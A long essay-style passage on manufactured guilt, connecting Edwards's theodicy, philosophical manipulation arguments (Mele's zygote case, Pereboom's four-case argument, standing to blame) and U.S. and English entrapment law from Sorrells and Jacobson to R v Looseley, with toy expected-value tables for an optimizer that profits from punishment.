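By Hill and colleagues' definition, Edwards's God does not entrap anyone, because he forbids sin and never asks anyone to commit it. Yet every sin is an induced wrong, since nobody would commit it if God had not created and arranged things as he did. Edwards explains that God did not create the first human with sin in his heart, because sin had to come, and be seen to come, from the creature's own imperfection. Instead, God put him in circumstances where, without further help, he would certainly sin. The official does much the same to the clerk with debts, and a rule that forbids only soliciting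 wrongdoing would not stop either of them.

### Commanding one thing and decreeing another

Stratton and Erasmus (2018), in *Divine Determinism and the Problem of Hell*, argue that a loving God would not determine anyone to damnation, and that the Bible says he doesn't desire it. Edwards answers this kind of objection by distinguishing God's *will of command*, which concerns what he loves in itself, from his *will of decree*, which concerns what is best as part of everything that happens. God hates sin and has no liking for a creature's misery, but wills both for the sake of the whole. On this view, God doesn't punish for its own sake, as Carlon's sadistic state does, but he still has an incentive to bring about wrongdoing that he can punish.

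The philosopher Derk Pereboom, whom Hart quotes, finds it unconscionable for God to damn people after determining them to sin. Against this kind of objection, Edwards argues that guilt depends on the nature of an act of will, not its cause. Ingratitude, for example, is hateful whatever produced it. He adds that if an act could be bad only because its cause was bad, that cause would need a bad cause of its own, and so on without end.

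Hart points out that even if this is right, it explains only how God can justly condemn someone who deserves it, not why God would arrange for anyone to deserve it. The first question is about C − P, and the second is about the whole sum.

Edwards's account of guilt also applies to whoever arranges for the sin to happen. He allows that producing wickedness can itself be wicked, which would make two wrongs instead of one. He denies that God does wrong in this way, because God has the authority to order the world, acts from a good motive, and brings about more good than evil. The third defence fails if the display of justice is worth less than the sin and suffering it requires.

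## Alfred Mele's created wrongdoer and the question of guilt

Edwards held that guilt depends on what a person wills, regardless of what caused them to will it. If he was wrong, the people God determined to sin don't deserve hell, and punishing them produces suffering with no C to offset it. Similarly, if an optimizer makes someone blameless by steering them into a wrong, an accurate desert term would give the optimizer no reward for punishing them.

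Philosophers have studied such cases mostly to learn whether anyone can be responsible if *determinism* is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Compatibilists* think people can be, and *incompatibilists* think they can't. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys one of the main arguments for incompatibilism. It starts with somebody whom others have manipulated into doing wrong, and claims that everyone in a deterministic world is in the same position.

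The guilt in dispute is the kind retributivists care about. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, follows Derk Pereboom in calling it *basic desert*. In this sense, a person deserves blame just because she freely did something she knew was wrong, not because blaming her would do any good.

### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele introduced the best-known created wrongdoer in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and its deterministic laws, and works out from them that a zygote (a fertilized egg) with a particular arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She makes the zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control. He considers what to do, judges that a certain act is best, and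 does it. Mele doesn't specify the act, so this section assumes it is a murder.

Mele's *zygote argument* runs:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie isn't free and isn't morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie's zygote doesn't differ significantly from any normal zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

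Mele doesn't accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about premise 1, as Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, points out.

Diana never asks Ernie to do anything, so by Hill and colleagues' definition she hasn't entrapped him, but the murder he commits is an induced wrong. If premise 1 is true, she has arranged a killing and has nobody to punish for it, whereas if it is false, Ernie may deserve the full sentence for murder.

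### Professor Plum in four cases

Pereboom's *four-case argument* approaches ordinary determinism in stages. In every case Professor Plum kills a Ms. White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish than it would otherwise have been, and they know he will decide to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will often reason selfishly, and this eventually leads him to kill her.
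3. Plum's family and community train him to reason selfishly when he is too young to prevent it.
4. Nobody manipulates Plum. He grows up normally in a deterministic world and reasons just as selfishly.

Pereboom designs each case so that Plum meets the conditions compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. Plum acts in character, on a desire that he endorses and that isn't irresistible. He responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

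The argument's two premises are that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, and that no case differs from the next in a way that matters to responsibility. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible is that factors beyond his control determine his decision in all four cases.

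If he is right and determinism is true, nobody is guilty, so nobody can gain by manufacturing guilt. But a desert term would then assign no value to punishing anyone, including a thief whom nobody tempted, so this removes the incentive only by giving up retributivism.

*Libertarians* are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will because some of their choices are undetermined. On their view, an optimizer can produce guilty people as long as it leaves the choice open. The clerk with debts could have left the cash box alone, so if he takes the money he is guilty. Diana could no longer be certain that a person she made would commit a murder, but if she made a hundred people who each had an even chance of freely committing one, she could expect fifty murderers.

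An open choice may not always be enough to make someone blameworthy. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a gentle woman to whom manipulators give a killer's values overnight. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other, or pass out. She kills one. It is hard to blame her, although she could have done otherwise. De Marco and Cyr add that a similar case is difficult to construct for someone designed from the start, so Paru's case doesn't give libertarians much reason to excuse Diana's fifty.

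### If the designed person is guilty

Compatibilists can reply in two ways. In a *hard-line* reply, they deny that the manipulated person lacks responsibility. In a *soft-line* reply, they accept that he lacks it but identify a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes.

Fischer takes the hard line about Ernie by changing his parents' story step by step. Suppose John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident, despite using contraception. If anyone in a deterministic world can be responsible for what he does at thirty, this accident surely doesn't excuse Ernie. It wouldn't matter if they had wanted a baby, or even if they had chosen the moment of conception in the belief that it would lead to this very act. Putting Diana in their place changes nothing about Ernie. Fischer admits that someone who begins with Diana can reason in the other direction and excuse the Ernie conceived by accident.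 He calls this a stalemate, and thinks compatibilism needs support from elsewhere.

McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument in the same way. He starts with the ordinary Plum, who can feel remorse, pride and resentment and has had a normal moral upbringing. An open-minded person shouldn't assume that determinism excuses him. If the four cases are alike, they should also keep an open mind about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists alter. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility. That is enough to block Pereboom's argument, but it is a poor basis for a prison sentence.

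Harry Frankfurt went further, holding that the origin of the conditions that lead someone to choose has no effect on how freely he acts. This is close to Edwards's position, and it means that guilt can be manufactured deliberately. On this view, Diana gets all of C, and her scheme is a loss only if W + H + P is large enough.

McKenna's caution gives Ernie more protection. If there were an even chance that Ernie was guilty, the expected value of C would be halved, but he would suffer all of P either way, so a small expected gain would become a loss.

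Other philosophers hold that manipulated people are responsible, but less so. De Marco and Cyr report McKenna's suggestion that someone manipulated in adulthood is fully responsible for what he does afterwards but not for the character he acts from. An optimizer could then claim C for the act, but nothing extra for the vice behind it. Patrick Todd has argued that incompatibilists need only claim that Ernie is *less* blameworthy than he would otherwise be. Some compatibilists reply that they can accept this, and even that determinism makes everyone somewhat less blameworthy. In that case C would be smaller for every wrongdoer, whether or not anyone had created him.

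### How the wrongdoer came to be that way

Mele uses a different pair of characters to show that a person's history matters. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, and he freely set out to become someone who did such things wholeheartedly. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant Chuck's. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George, sees that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck and Sally have much the same values when they kill, but many people would blame only Chuck.

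Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates the conditions under which he thinks such a person has an excuse:

- For years her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed them so that the act attracted her.
- Because of the change, either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or she can do so only by drawing on other values that the manipulators gave her.

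Meeting all of these conditions is enough for an excuse, but failing to meet them doesn't prove guilt. An optimizer could still avoid them in many ways, such as by corrupting Sally over ten years instead of one night, or by choosing someone whose values had never ruled out the wrong. Ernie has no excuse of this kind, because he had no earlier values for Diana to erase.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza propose a stricter condition: people are responsible only if they see themselves as agents and fair targets for blame, and formed this view from appropriate evidence. Mele hesitates to require any past, because he can't rule out *instant agents*. He imagines a cloned body, kept unconscious for years, that receives a copy of a real person's psychology and then lives for no more than a minute. Mele is undecided whether this being is responsible for its first decision. Campbell's replica of Hitler raises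 the same doubt. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, an optimizer might have to let the copy live and learn for a while before it could be guilty of anything.

Recent soft-line replies focus on the neuroscientists' button. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) argues that when neuroscientists manipulate Plum directly, he isn't exercising his own intentional agency. If that is right, the neuroscientists haven't produced a guilty killer.

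In *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Turyn (2026) compares the button to bubble wrap around a glass. The glass is still fragile, but the wrap *masks* its fragility by keeping it from breaking as it normally would. Similarly, a shove masks a person's ability to control where she steps, and stress can mask the ability to judge what to say. Turyn argues that masking reduces blame if it actually interferes with what the person does and she isn't responsible for the masking. Masking also comes in degrees, so someone who stumbles after a light shove but could still have avoided another person's foot is more to blame for treading on it than someone who lost all control after a hard shove.

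The button masks Plum's ability to decide based on reasons, so his decision is less his own. But if neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth, nothing interferes with his abilities, because the programming gave him those abilities. Turyn accepts that this Plum is responsible for the murder.

That distinction may be sound, but an optimizer seeking punishable guilt could easily exploit it. On Turyn's account, an official who pressures a clerk until he steals reduces the guilt he hopes to punish, while designing a dishonest clerk from scratch would leave the guilt undiminished. The official would therefore have reason to create a wrongdoer, though most people judge this worse than pressuring an existing person.

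A theory could excuse Ernie on the grounds that Diana planned his act. De Marco and Cyr describe soft-line views of this kind, on which a victim is less responsible because of how the act relates to someone else's plan. Diana's plan would then defeat itself, because it would reduce Ernie's guilt. These views have trouble with the case of Natalie, who is as gentle as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight. If only manipulation by another person provides an excuse, Natalie is guilty and Sally isn't, although their values changed in the same way. An optimizer could also exploit such storms by not warning anyone about them.

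McKenna thinks soft-line replies usually only postpone the problem. If a compatibilist names a condition that the victim fails to meet, an incompatibilist can often redesign the case so that the victim meets it. An optimizer with a desert term would have the same reason to redesign its methods.

### Pressure just below the threshold

Most real targets are more like the clerk than like Ernie or Sally. Somebody tempts or pressures them, which makes them more likely to do wrong but may also excuse what they do.

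Suppose pressure runs from 0 to 10, and each level adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the target does wrong. Let W = 10, P = 6, H = 0 and C = 18. This C is above Moore's limit, so a punished wrong by a fully guilty person adds 2. Guilt might be complete up to a threshold and then vanish, say from level 7 upwards. Or it might fall by a tenth with each level, and W, P and C would all shrink in proportion. The optimizer doesn't punish people who have a full excuse, and for simplicity their acts count as zero.

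| Pressure | Chance of the wrong | Expected gain with a threshold at 7 | Expected gain if guilt falls gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 70% | 0 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 80% | 0 | 0.32 |

With a threshold, the optimizer does best at level 6, or at 6.99 if it can adjust the pressure that finely. The excuse protects people from extreme pressure, but it also rewards the optimizer for applying as much as it can without excusing them. If guilt falls gradually, the optimizer does best at level 5 and still gains, but less than half as much.

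Gradual excuses work much better if W doesn't shrink along with the guilt. Bringing about a theft may be just as bad when the thief is only partly to blame. If W stays at 10 while C and P fall, level 1 has an expected gain of only 0.08, and level 2 produces a loss. The incentive to press people hard disappears, because pressure makes punishing them less good but leaves the wrong just as bad.

This depends on counting W. An official whose score is just C − P would still do best at level 5, where the expected score is 3 points.

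People also differ in how much pressure they can withstand. An optimizer that could choose its targets would select people with a known weakness, who give in long before the pressure is strong enough to excuse them.

### Who may punish the target

Capes describes such a person in *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*. The mob has kidnapped Jen's children and will return them only if she gets somebody to hit her in the face in anger, without explaining why. Jen, a psychologist, knows that her patient George is very sensitive about his looks. At his next appointment she insults his appearance until he slaps her. George is normally peaceful and would never have hit her otherwise, but he could have stopped himself and he knew it was wrong, so he deserves some blame. Suppose that once her children are safe, Jen sends a film of the session to the police and prosecutes him as far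 as the law allows.

Capes argues that Jen lacks the *standing* to punish George, meaning she isn't morally entitled to do it even if he deserves it. Punishing someone expresses opposition to what he did. Jen can't express that opposition in good faith, because she wanted George to hit her and did everything she could to make it happen.

Todd (2012) began this part of the debate with the opposite aim. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, he finds it strikingly counterintuitive that manipulators could blame the people they manipulate. His example is a God who has scripted every event in a deterministic world, including a murder by Ernie. A compatibilist has to say that Ernie is guilty but that God lacks the standing to blame him. Todd argues that this explanation fails because involvement in someone's wrong removes standing only if the involvement was itself wrong or reduced the other person's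 freedom. On compatibilist assumptions, God's involvement wasn't wrong, since the script produces the best possible world, and Ernie still acts freely. Todd concludes that incompatibilism, on which Ernie isn't guilty, is the better explanation.

King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, replies that if Ernie were innocent, it would be equally wrong for anybody to blame him, but it seems especially wrong for God to do so. King also thinks that even innocent involvement in what someone does can undermine one's standing to blame them for it. In King's example, Linus is trying to lose weight and has promised his family he will. Charlie takes him to a restaurant next to an excellent ice cream shop. Charlie may have done nothing wrong, and Linus is wholly responsible for the ice cream he eats, but Charlie is in no position to scold him for it.

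In a later paper, *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, Todd argues that standing depends on whether the blamer is committed to the values in question. If compatibilism were true, God could keep his standing, because he could condemn lying and still include some lies in the best overall script. Edwards's distinction between what God commands and what he decrees works in much the same way. Capes answers that God could still oppose lying in general, but could not in good faith oppose a particular lie he deliberately brought about.

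The cash-box official lacks standing on either account, since he arranged the clerk's theft and hopes for more thefts. But the clerk is no less guilty, so somebody else can still collect C by punishing him. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose account of standing Todd discusses, held that a critic's involvement in the wrong leaves third parties "entirely free" to condemn the wrongdoer. An optimizer could therefore tempt the clerk and give the evidence to an honest prosecutor who knew nothing of the plan.

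A rule about standing would remove the gain only if it also covered whoever took over the case. Extending the rule this way is easier to defend when the tempter and the punisher belong to the same institution, as a police officer and a criminal court arguably do.

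## Jacobson v. United States and the predisposition test

In American federal law, a defendant can plead entrapment if an officer induced the crime, even if the prosecutor acted honestly, because the courts treat both as the government. A successful plea leads to an acquittal. But the defence is open only to people who lacked *predisposition*, meaning readiness to commit the offence before any official contact. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) is the leading decision on what the government has to prove about predisposition.

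### Twenty-six months of letters

In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines of photographs of nude preteen and teenage boys from a California bookstore. He testified that he had expected pictures of adults. The photographs did not show sexual activity, and buying them was then legal. Within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children through the mail. That same month, postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookstore's mailing list.

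Starting in January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson as five invented organizations and an invented pen pal. The first organization sent a questionnaire, on which he indicated some interest in sexual material about pre-teens but added that he opposed paedophilia. Another posed as a group lobbying against laws that restricted sexual freedom. The pen pal was a postal employee who used a tactic called "mirroring", claiming to share whatever interests the target had. Jacobson wrote that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties, and stopped writing after two letters.

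In the spring of 1987, after 26 months of mailings, the agencies offered Jacobson illegal material. He placed an order with a fictitious Canadian company, which never filled it. Then a fictitious Far Eastern company wrote to him, complaining of censorship and of "hysterical nonsense" in the American media about pornography. He ordered a magazine from its catalogue, and agents arrested him after delivering a photocopy. In his house they found the 1984 magazines and the government's own mailings, but nothing else to suggest an interest in such material.

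A jury rejected Jacobson's entrapment defence, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. The Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four. Justice White, for the majority, accepted that Jacobson was predisposed by the time he ordered the magazine, but held that prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had been predisposed before the government first approached him. His 1984 order did not prove this, because it was legal when he placed it and most people obey the law even when they disapprove of it. His answers to the letters showed his inclinations, but not that he would break the law to act on them. He responded to the catalogues only after the government had spent more than two years telling him that he had, or should have, a right to such material.

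Justice O'Connor, dissenting, noted that Jacobson had two chances to buy illegal material and took both. Nobody had threatened him or played on his sympathy, and he could have thrown the letters away. She thought courts should measure predisposition from the moment agents first suggest a crime. Otherwise, a corrupt official could claim that hearing how much money was available had created his disposition to take a bribe. White replied that if agents had simply made the offer and Jacobson had promptly accepted, he would probably have had no defence. This reply covers ordinary stings but doesn't settle how much preparation by agents is too much.

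### Two reasons for acquitting the target

The Court had first applied the defence sixty years earlier. In July 1930 a prohibition agent posing as a tourist visited a factory worker named Sorrells in North Carolina. The two had served in the same division in the First World War and talked about the war. The agent asked for whisky at least three times before Sorrells went out and came back with half a gallon, which he sold for $5. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider entrapment and sentenced Sorrells to 18 months. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), the Court reversed the conviction.

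Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that Congress could not have meant the law to cover people "otherwise innocent" whom officials had lured into an offence in order to punish them. On this view, Sorrells was not guilty. Justice Roberts agreed with overturning the conviction, but thought that an entrapped person could be guilty and that courts should still refuse to help the government complete such a scheme.

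Hughes also had to separate entrapment from an older defence, that no crime took place because the supposed victim had consented. He cites the case of the thief-taker Stephen McDaniel as one example. That defence could not help Sorrells, because he really had sold whisky.

The choice between Hughes's reason and Roberts's determined the legal test, as the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains in *United States v. Mayfield* (2014). Hughes's aim of sparing innocent people leads to the *subjective test*, in which a jury examines the target. The defence then requires both that officials induced the crime and that the target was not predisposed to commit it. Roberts's aim of keeping courts out of official misconduct leads to the *objective test*, in which a judge examines what the police did. Officers entrap someone under this test when they use methods likely to draw an ordinary law-abiding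 person into crime, whether or not the target was predisposed. English courts also concentrate on official conduct, and stay prosecutions that result from entrapment as an abuse of process.

The Supreme Court kept the subjective test in *Sherman v. United States* (1958). Sherman was being treated for heroin addiction when he met Kalchinian, a fellow patient who was secretly an informant. Kalchinian claimed to be in withdrawal and begged for help finding heroin. Sherman refused several times, then gave in and shared some with him for half the purchase price plus expenses. Sherman received a ten-year sentence. The Court overturned the conviction, declaring that the police's function "does not include the manufacturing of crime". It held that Sherman's two earlier drug convictions, which were nine and five years old, did not prove he was ready to sell when Kalchinian approached him.

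Richard Russell's case was harder for supporters of the subjective test. In December 1969 an undercover agent offered a group in Washington State a scarce ingredient for methamphetamine in return for half of what they made with it. The group had been making the drug since May and continued after he left. Russell conceded that a jury could find him predisposed. In *United States v. Russell* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this concession defeated his entrapment defence.

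Justice Stewart's dissent contains much of the case for the objective test. He argued that a target is equally guilty whoever does the tempting, so the defence must depend on the tempter's conduct. The subjective test also lets prosecutors bring up rumours and old crimes, which may turn a jury against the defendant. It allows officials to entrap people with criminal records, confident that the record will defeat the defence. The majority replied that someone who planned a crime and carried it out should not go free just because the same inducement might have seduced a hypothetical person who wasn't predisposed.

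The government played an even larger part in *Hampton v. United States* (1976). Hampton said an informant had supplied the heroin he sold to government agents. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–3, and three of the five justices in the majority said that a predisposed person cannot claim entrapment, whatever officials have done.

The predisposition test leaves a large gap for an optimizer that gains from punishment. Jurors decide whether the target would have committed that kind of crime without official help, but they don't have to consider how many times. Officials could supply a predisposed dealer with heroin and buy it back twenty times, although he would otherwise have made only two sales. They would have induced the other eighteen, and the defence would not cover any of them.

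### Would the target have done it anyway?

In *Mayfield*, the Seventh Circuit describes predisposition as "chiefly probabilistic, not psychological". It depends on the probability, *b*, that the target would have committed this kind of crime if officials had left him alone.

The theft from the first section, with W = 10, H = 20, P = 5 and C = 8, shows why *b* matters. The theft makes the world worse by 30 if it goes unpunished, while a harmless sting followed by punishment makes it worse by only 7. A sting that replaces a real theft therefore improves matters by 23, but a sting on someone who would never have stolen anything makes matters worse by 7. The expected change is 30*b* − 7, which is positive when *b* is above about 23 per cent. The cash-box official scores 3 points in every case, so he has no reason to care about *b* unless a court acquits people for whom it was low.

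A person who is already offending, such as Russell, has a high *b*. It was probably low for Sherman, who was trying to give up drugs and refused until Kalchinian wore him down. The difficult case is someone willing to commit a crime who lacks the means, like the defendants in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994).

William Pickard, an Arkansas orthodontist, had lost money on cinemas, an amusement park and his wife's cookbooks, then set up an international finance company with Arnold Hollingsworth, a farmer. It never found a customer, and in May 1990 Pickard advertised one of its foreign banking licences in *USA Today* for $29,950. A customs agent saw the advertisement while attending a seminar on money laundering and guessed that the seller might be interested in laundering. The agent was the only person who replied. After some inconclusive conversations and a silence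 of more than five months, the agent called again with $200,000 of government money available. Pickard exchanged the agent's cash for bank transfers and took a fee of about ten per cent. Hollingsworth made one of the trips involved. A jury convicted both men.

The appeals court ordered the acquittal of Pickard and Hollingsworth by six votes to five. Judge Richard Posner wrote that predisposition has "positional as well as dispositional force". A target's training, experience, occupation or acquaintances must make it likely that some real criminal would have drawn him into the crime if the government hadn't. The two men had no underworld contacts and no working bank, and Posner thought no real criminal would have hired them. He compared them to a man who would happily become a counterfeiter but doesn't know how, so officials buy him a printer, hire his staff and leave him only a button to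 press.

The table compares the three kinds of target, using the theft's numbers and invented values of *b*.

| Target | *b* | Expected change from a sting | If predisposition means willingness | If it also requires position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already offending | 90% | +20 | No defence | No defence |
| Willing, but without means | 5% | −5.5 | No defence | Entrapped |
| Unwilling until worn down | 5% | −5.5 | Entrapped | Entrapped |

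In the middle row, the sting reveals a vice that already existed but creates a wrong that would not otherwise have happened. Whether this is an improvement depends on what W measures. For Moore, W was the badness of a wicked state of mind. If W is only the badness of Pickard's greed and willingness, it existed before the agent called, and punishing him adds C − P, or 3. If W is the badness of the act, the agent brought it about, and the total falls by 7 when *b* is zero. So people who think bad character deserves punishment have some reason to side with the dissenting judges. People who think only acts deserve punishment should object to the sting, although they may still have to say that Pickard was guilty once he had laundered the money.

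Posner thought that criminal law exists to prevent harmful conduct, not to improve people's characters, and that convicting two harmless men did nothing to prevent it. His argument didn't rely on what the men deserved.

The dissenters disputed that the defendants were harmless. Judge Coffey noted that Pickard was the first to suggest breaking up the cash to avoid reporting rules, and that he had searched the agent for a recording device. Judge Easterbrook wrote that there was a booming private market in currency crime, which people with less money and intelligence than Pickard entered without the government's help. He added that prosecutors could choose to "throw the harmless fish back", but that judges had no such power. McAdams (2007), in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth*, replies that Coffey's evidence shows only that Pickard was willing, not that any criminal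 would have hired him.

Easterbrook's point is stronger because it concerns *b* itself. Posner accepted that a person can be predisposed to commit a crime before he has the means. If Pickard had already decided to smuggle arms to Cuba and lacked only a boat, an agent who told him where to buy one would not have entrapped him, since somebody else might easily have told him. The result therefore depends on how hard the missing means are to get, and judges may know little about that. Willing people without means are also common targets in terrorism stings, where the entrapment defence rarely succeeds.

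Other appeals courts were slow to adopt Posner's positional requirement. McAdams reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected it in 1997, partly because nobody is in a position to bribe an official until the official cooperates. The Fifth Circuit agreed to consider the requirement in *United States v. Brace* (1998) but found that the defendant had not raised it properly at trial.

### Judging a disposition by what came later

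Nobody can observe *b*, and courts seldom have direct evidence of what a target was thinking before agents approached him, so they rely heavily on what he did afterwards. The Seventh Circuit treats reluctance as the most important sign that someone was not predisposed, but reluctance can be ambiguous. Pickard repeatedly asked whether the agent worked for the government, and Coffey took this as fear of being caught rather than unwillingness to break the law.

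Acceptance is also ambiguous evidence of predisposition, and becomes more so as the pressure rises. Suppose half the people whom agents approach are predisposed, and 90 per cent of those accept. If only 5 per cent of the others accept a plain offer, about 95 per cent of all those who accept are predisposed. If a long campaign persuades 60 per cent of the others, only 60 per cent of those who accept are predisposed. Posner made the same point without numbers, arguing that the greater the inducement, the less we learn from a person's giving in to it.

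Even a plain offer can be weak evidence if agents choose their targets badly. If only one person in ten is predisposed and the acceptance rates for a plain offer stay the same, a third of those who accept are not predisposed. White's statement in *Jacobson* that readily committing a crime "amply demonstrates" predisposition is true only when agents have good reason to suspect the people they approach. He also quoted 1980 Justice Department guidelines that would help agents choose targets better. Under them, FBI agents were not to offer an inducement without a reasonable indication that the target was involved in similar crimes, unless the opportunity was designed to attract predisposed people. The guidelines were internal, however, and O'Connor noted that the Court had never required reasonable suspicion to begin an investigation.

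*Mayfield* shows how this kind of inference can go wrong. Leslie Mayfield had served a long sentence for crimes connected with an armed carjacking. In 2009 a co-worker named Potts, secretly a paid informant, singled him out because of his record and urged him to help rob a drug stash house that did not exist. By Mayfield's account, he refused for weeks. Potts then gave him $180 for car repairs and later hinted that a gang would punish him if he didn't repay it, and Mayfield agreed to the robbery. The trial judge did not let him argue entrapment, a jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 322 months.

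A Seventh Circuit panel upheld the conviction by two to one, reasoning that only someone already predisposed would take part in so dangerous a crime. By that reasoning, officials could prove predisposition to any serious crime just by persuading someone to commit it. The full Seventh Circuit disagreed and ordered a new trial, because a strong enough inducement can also persuade people who are not predisposed.

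Luke William Hunt, a philosopher and former FBI agent, thinks the problem is the counterfactual question itself. In *The Possible World Defense*, published on the Blog of the APA, he imagines a man, Michael, who has given up sugary coffee drinks on his doctor's advice. The owner of his café invents an irresistible new one, gets him hooked again, and says that Michael would have bought one somewhere else anyway. Hunt objects that this is a claim about a *possible world*, a way things could have gone but didn't. He finds it unclear what such worlds are, and how a jury could know beyond reasonable doubt what happens in one.

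The first worry seems less serious. Courts decide what would otherwise have happened whenever they ask whether a careless driver caused an injury, and they do so without a theory of possible worlds. Knowing what the target would have done is a real problem, but the prosecution has the burden of proof, so a jury that can't tell should acquit him.

Hunt also doubts that people have traits they display in every situation. Even how much Michael ate at breakfast might change what he orders. This is a stronger objection to confident predictions about a particular morning than to a judgment that someone was likely to offend sooner or later. Hunt's related complaint, that calling a person "predisposed" treats him as unable to make a responsible choice, is harder to answer. Michael had changed his habits, as Sherman was trying to do, and the owner gives him no credit for it in making the excuse.

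Hunt's last objection is that undercover agents themselves do things that would normally be crimes, and the subjective test mostly keeps courts from asking whether this was reasonable. *Hampton* is a clear example. Hunt would have courts judge the police's tactics instead. Stewart's version still involves a counterfactual, because a judge must ask whether the tactics could have drawn in someone who wasn't ready to offend. Nobody can observe what one defendant would have done without the sting, but Stewart's question is about people in general, and researchers could in principle study how often people give in to a given tactic.

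### The federal rule after Mayfield

Federal courts have kept the subjective test, and *Jacobson* was still the Supreme Court's most recent entrapment decision when the Seventh Circuit restated the law in 2014. The Seventh Circuit defined inducement as more than a suggestion or an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime. Officials must also create a risk that a person who would not otherwise commit the crime will do so, for example by asking repeatedly, making threats, appealing to friendship or need, or promising an unusual reward. Most federal appeals courts take a similar approach, but the Second Circuit counts almost any official suggestion of a crime as inducement, so the remaining question is whether the defendant was predisposed to commit it.

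In the Seventh Circuit, a defendant is predisposed if he was ready and willing to commit the crime and probably would have done so without the government's involvement, or if he actively wanted to commit it but had not yet found the means. The second half is meant for people like the smuggler without a boat, but read broadly it could also cover the would-be counterfeiter, whom Posner meant to protect. A past conviction for a similar crime is evidence of predisposition but doesn't prove it on its own. A defendant who can point to some evidence of both inducement and lack of predisposition is entitled to put the defence to a jury, and the prosecution must then disprove entrapment beyond reasonable doubt.

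The court is less clear about timing. In its summary, it measures predisposition at the time the government "first proposed the crime", which was O'Connor's position in *Jacobson*. Elsewhere it uses the majority's earlier point, before officials try to influence the target at all. A court that took the summary literally could let agents spend two years changing someone's mind, as long as they didn't mention a crime until the end.

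The defence covers temptation by informants as well as by officers, but not by private criminals. Informants may still profit from tempting people into crime. *Mayfield* mentions an informant who was promised 25 per cent of the proceeds of stings he helped the Drug Enforcement Administration to arrange. An informant with such a deal loses no money when a defendant is acquitted for entrapment, unless the payment depends on a conviction.

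## R v Looseley and crimes created by the state

An American jury that accepts an entrapment defence acquits the defendant. In England an entrapped person is still guilty, but a judge can refuse to let the trial go ahead. The leading decision is *R v Looseley* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, tried to distinguish detecting crime from creating it.

### Two heroin deals

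The Lords heard two appeals together. In one, police were investigating a pub where they suspected drug dealing, and somebody gave an undercover officer Looseley's name as a possible source. The officer phoned him, they agreed a price, and Looseley sold him heroin three times. In the other, which the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers* summarizes, officers sold a man cheap contraband cigarettes and then asked him for heroin. He said he was "not really into heroin". They sold him more cigarettes and kept talking to him until he found a supplier. After his arrest he said he had been doing them "a favour for a favour".

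The Lords upheld Looseley's conviction because the officer had behaved like any other customer. They thought the trial judge was right to stop the other man's trial, because heroin buyers don't ordinarily offer cheap cigarettes. One of the five, Lord Scott, doubted that the cigarettes were enough of an inducement to make the prosecution unfair.

Neither result depended on whether the defendant was guilty. In *R v Sang* (1979) the Lords had held that English law has no entrapment defence. Like Justice Stewart, they thought targets are equally guilty whoever tempts them. Lord Fraser said that Eve's excuse, that the serpent beguiled her, was at most a reason for a lighter sentence.

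*Looseley* left this unchanged but confirmed that a judge can order a *stay of proceedings*, which permanently ends a prosecution without a verdict. *Sang is Dead, Loosely Speaking* (Bronitt, 2002) quotes Lord Nicholls as writing that the court excuses the defendant "not because he is less culpable, although he may be", but because the police behaved improperly. In the notation of earlier sections, C is still available, but the court declines to collect it.

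Australian courts instead exclude evidence obtained through entrapment. Bronitt prefers a stay, because prosecutors who lose an officer's testimony may still have enough other evidence to convict.

### The test and how judges apply it

Lord Nicholls suggested asking whether the police gave the defendant no more than "an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime", meaning that they behaved as other people might have in the circumstances. In one of his examples, plain-clothes officers bought cans of lager from a shopkeeper whose licence didn't allow him to sell them singly. At the other extreme, an officer keeps badgering a vulnerable addict for drugs, offering more and more money until the addict gives in.

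Lord Hoffmann thought no single test would always give the right answer. Judges also consider:

- whether the police reasonably suspected a particular person, or crime in a particular place;
- whether senior officers authorized and supervised the operation;
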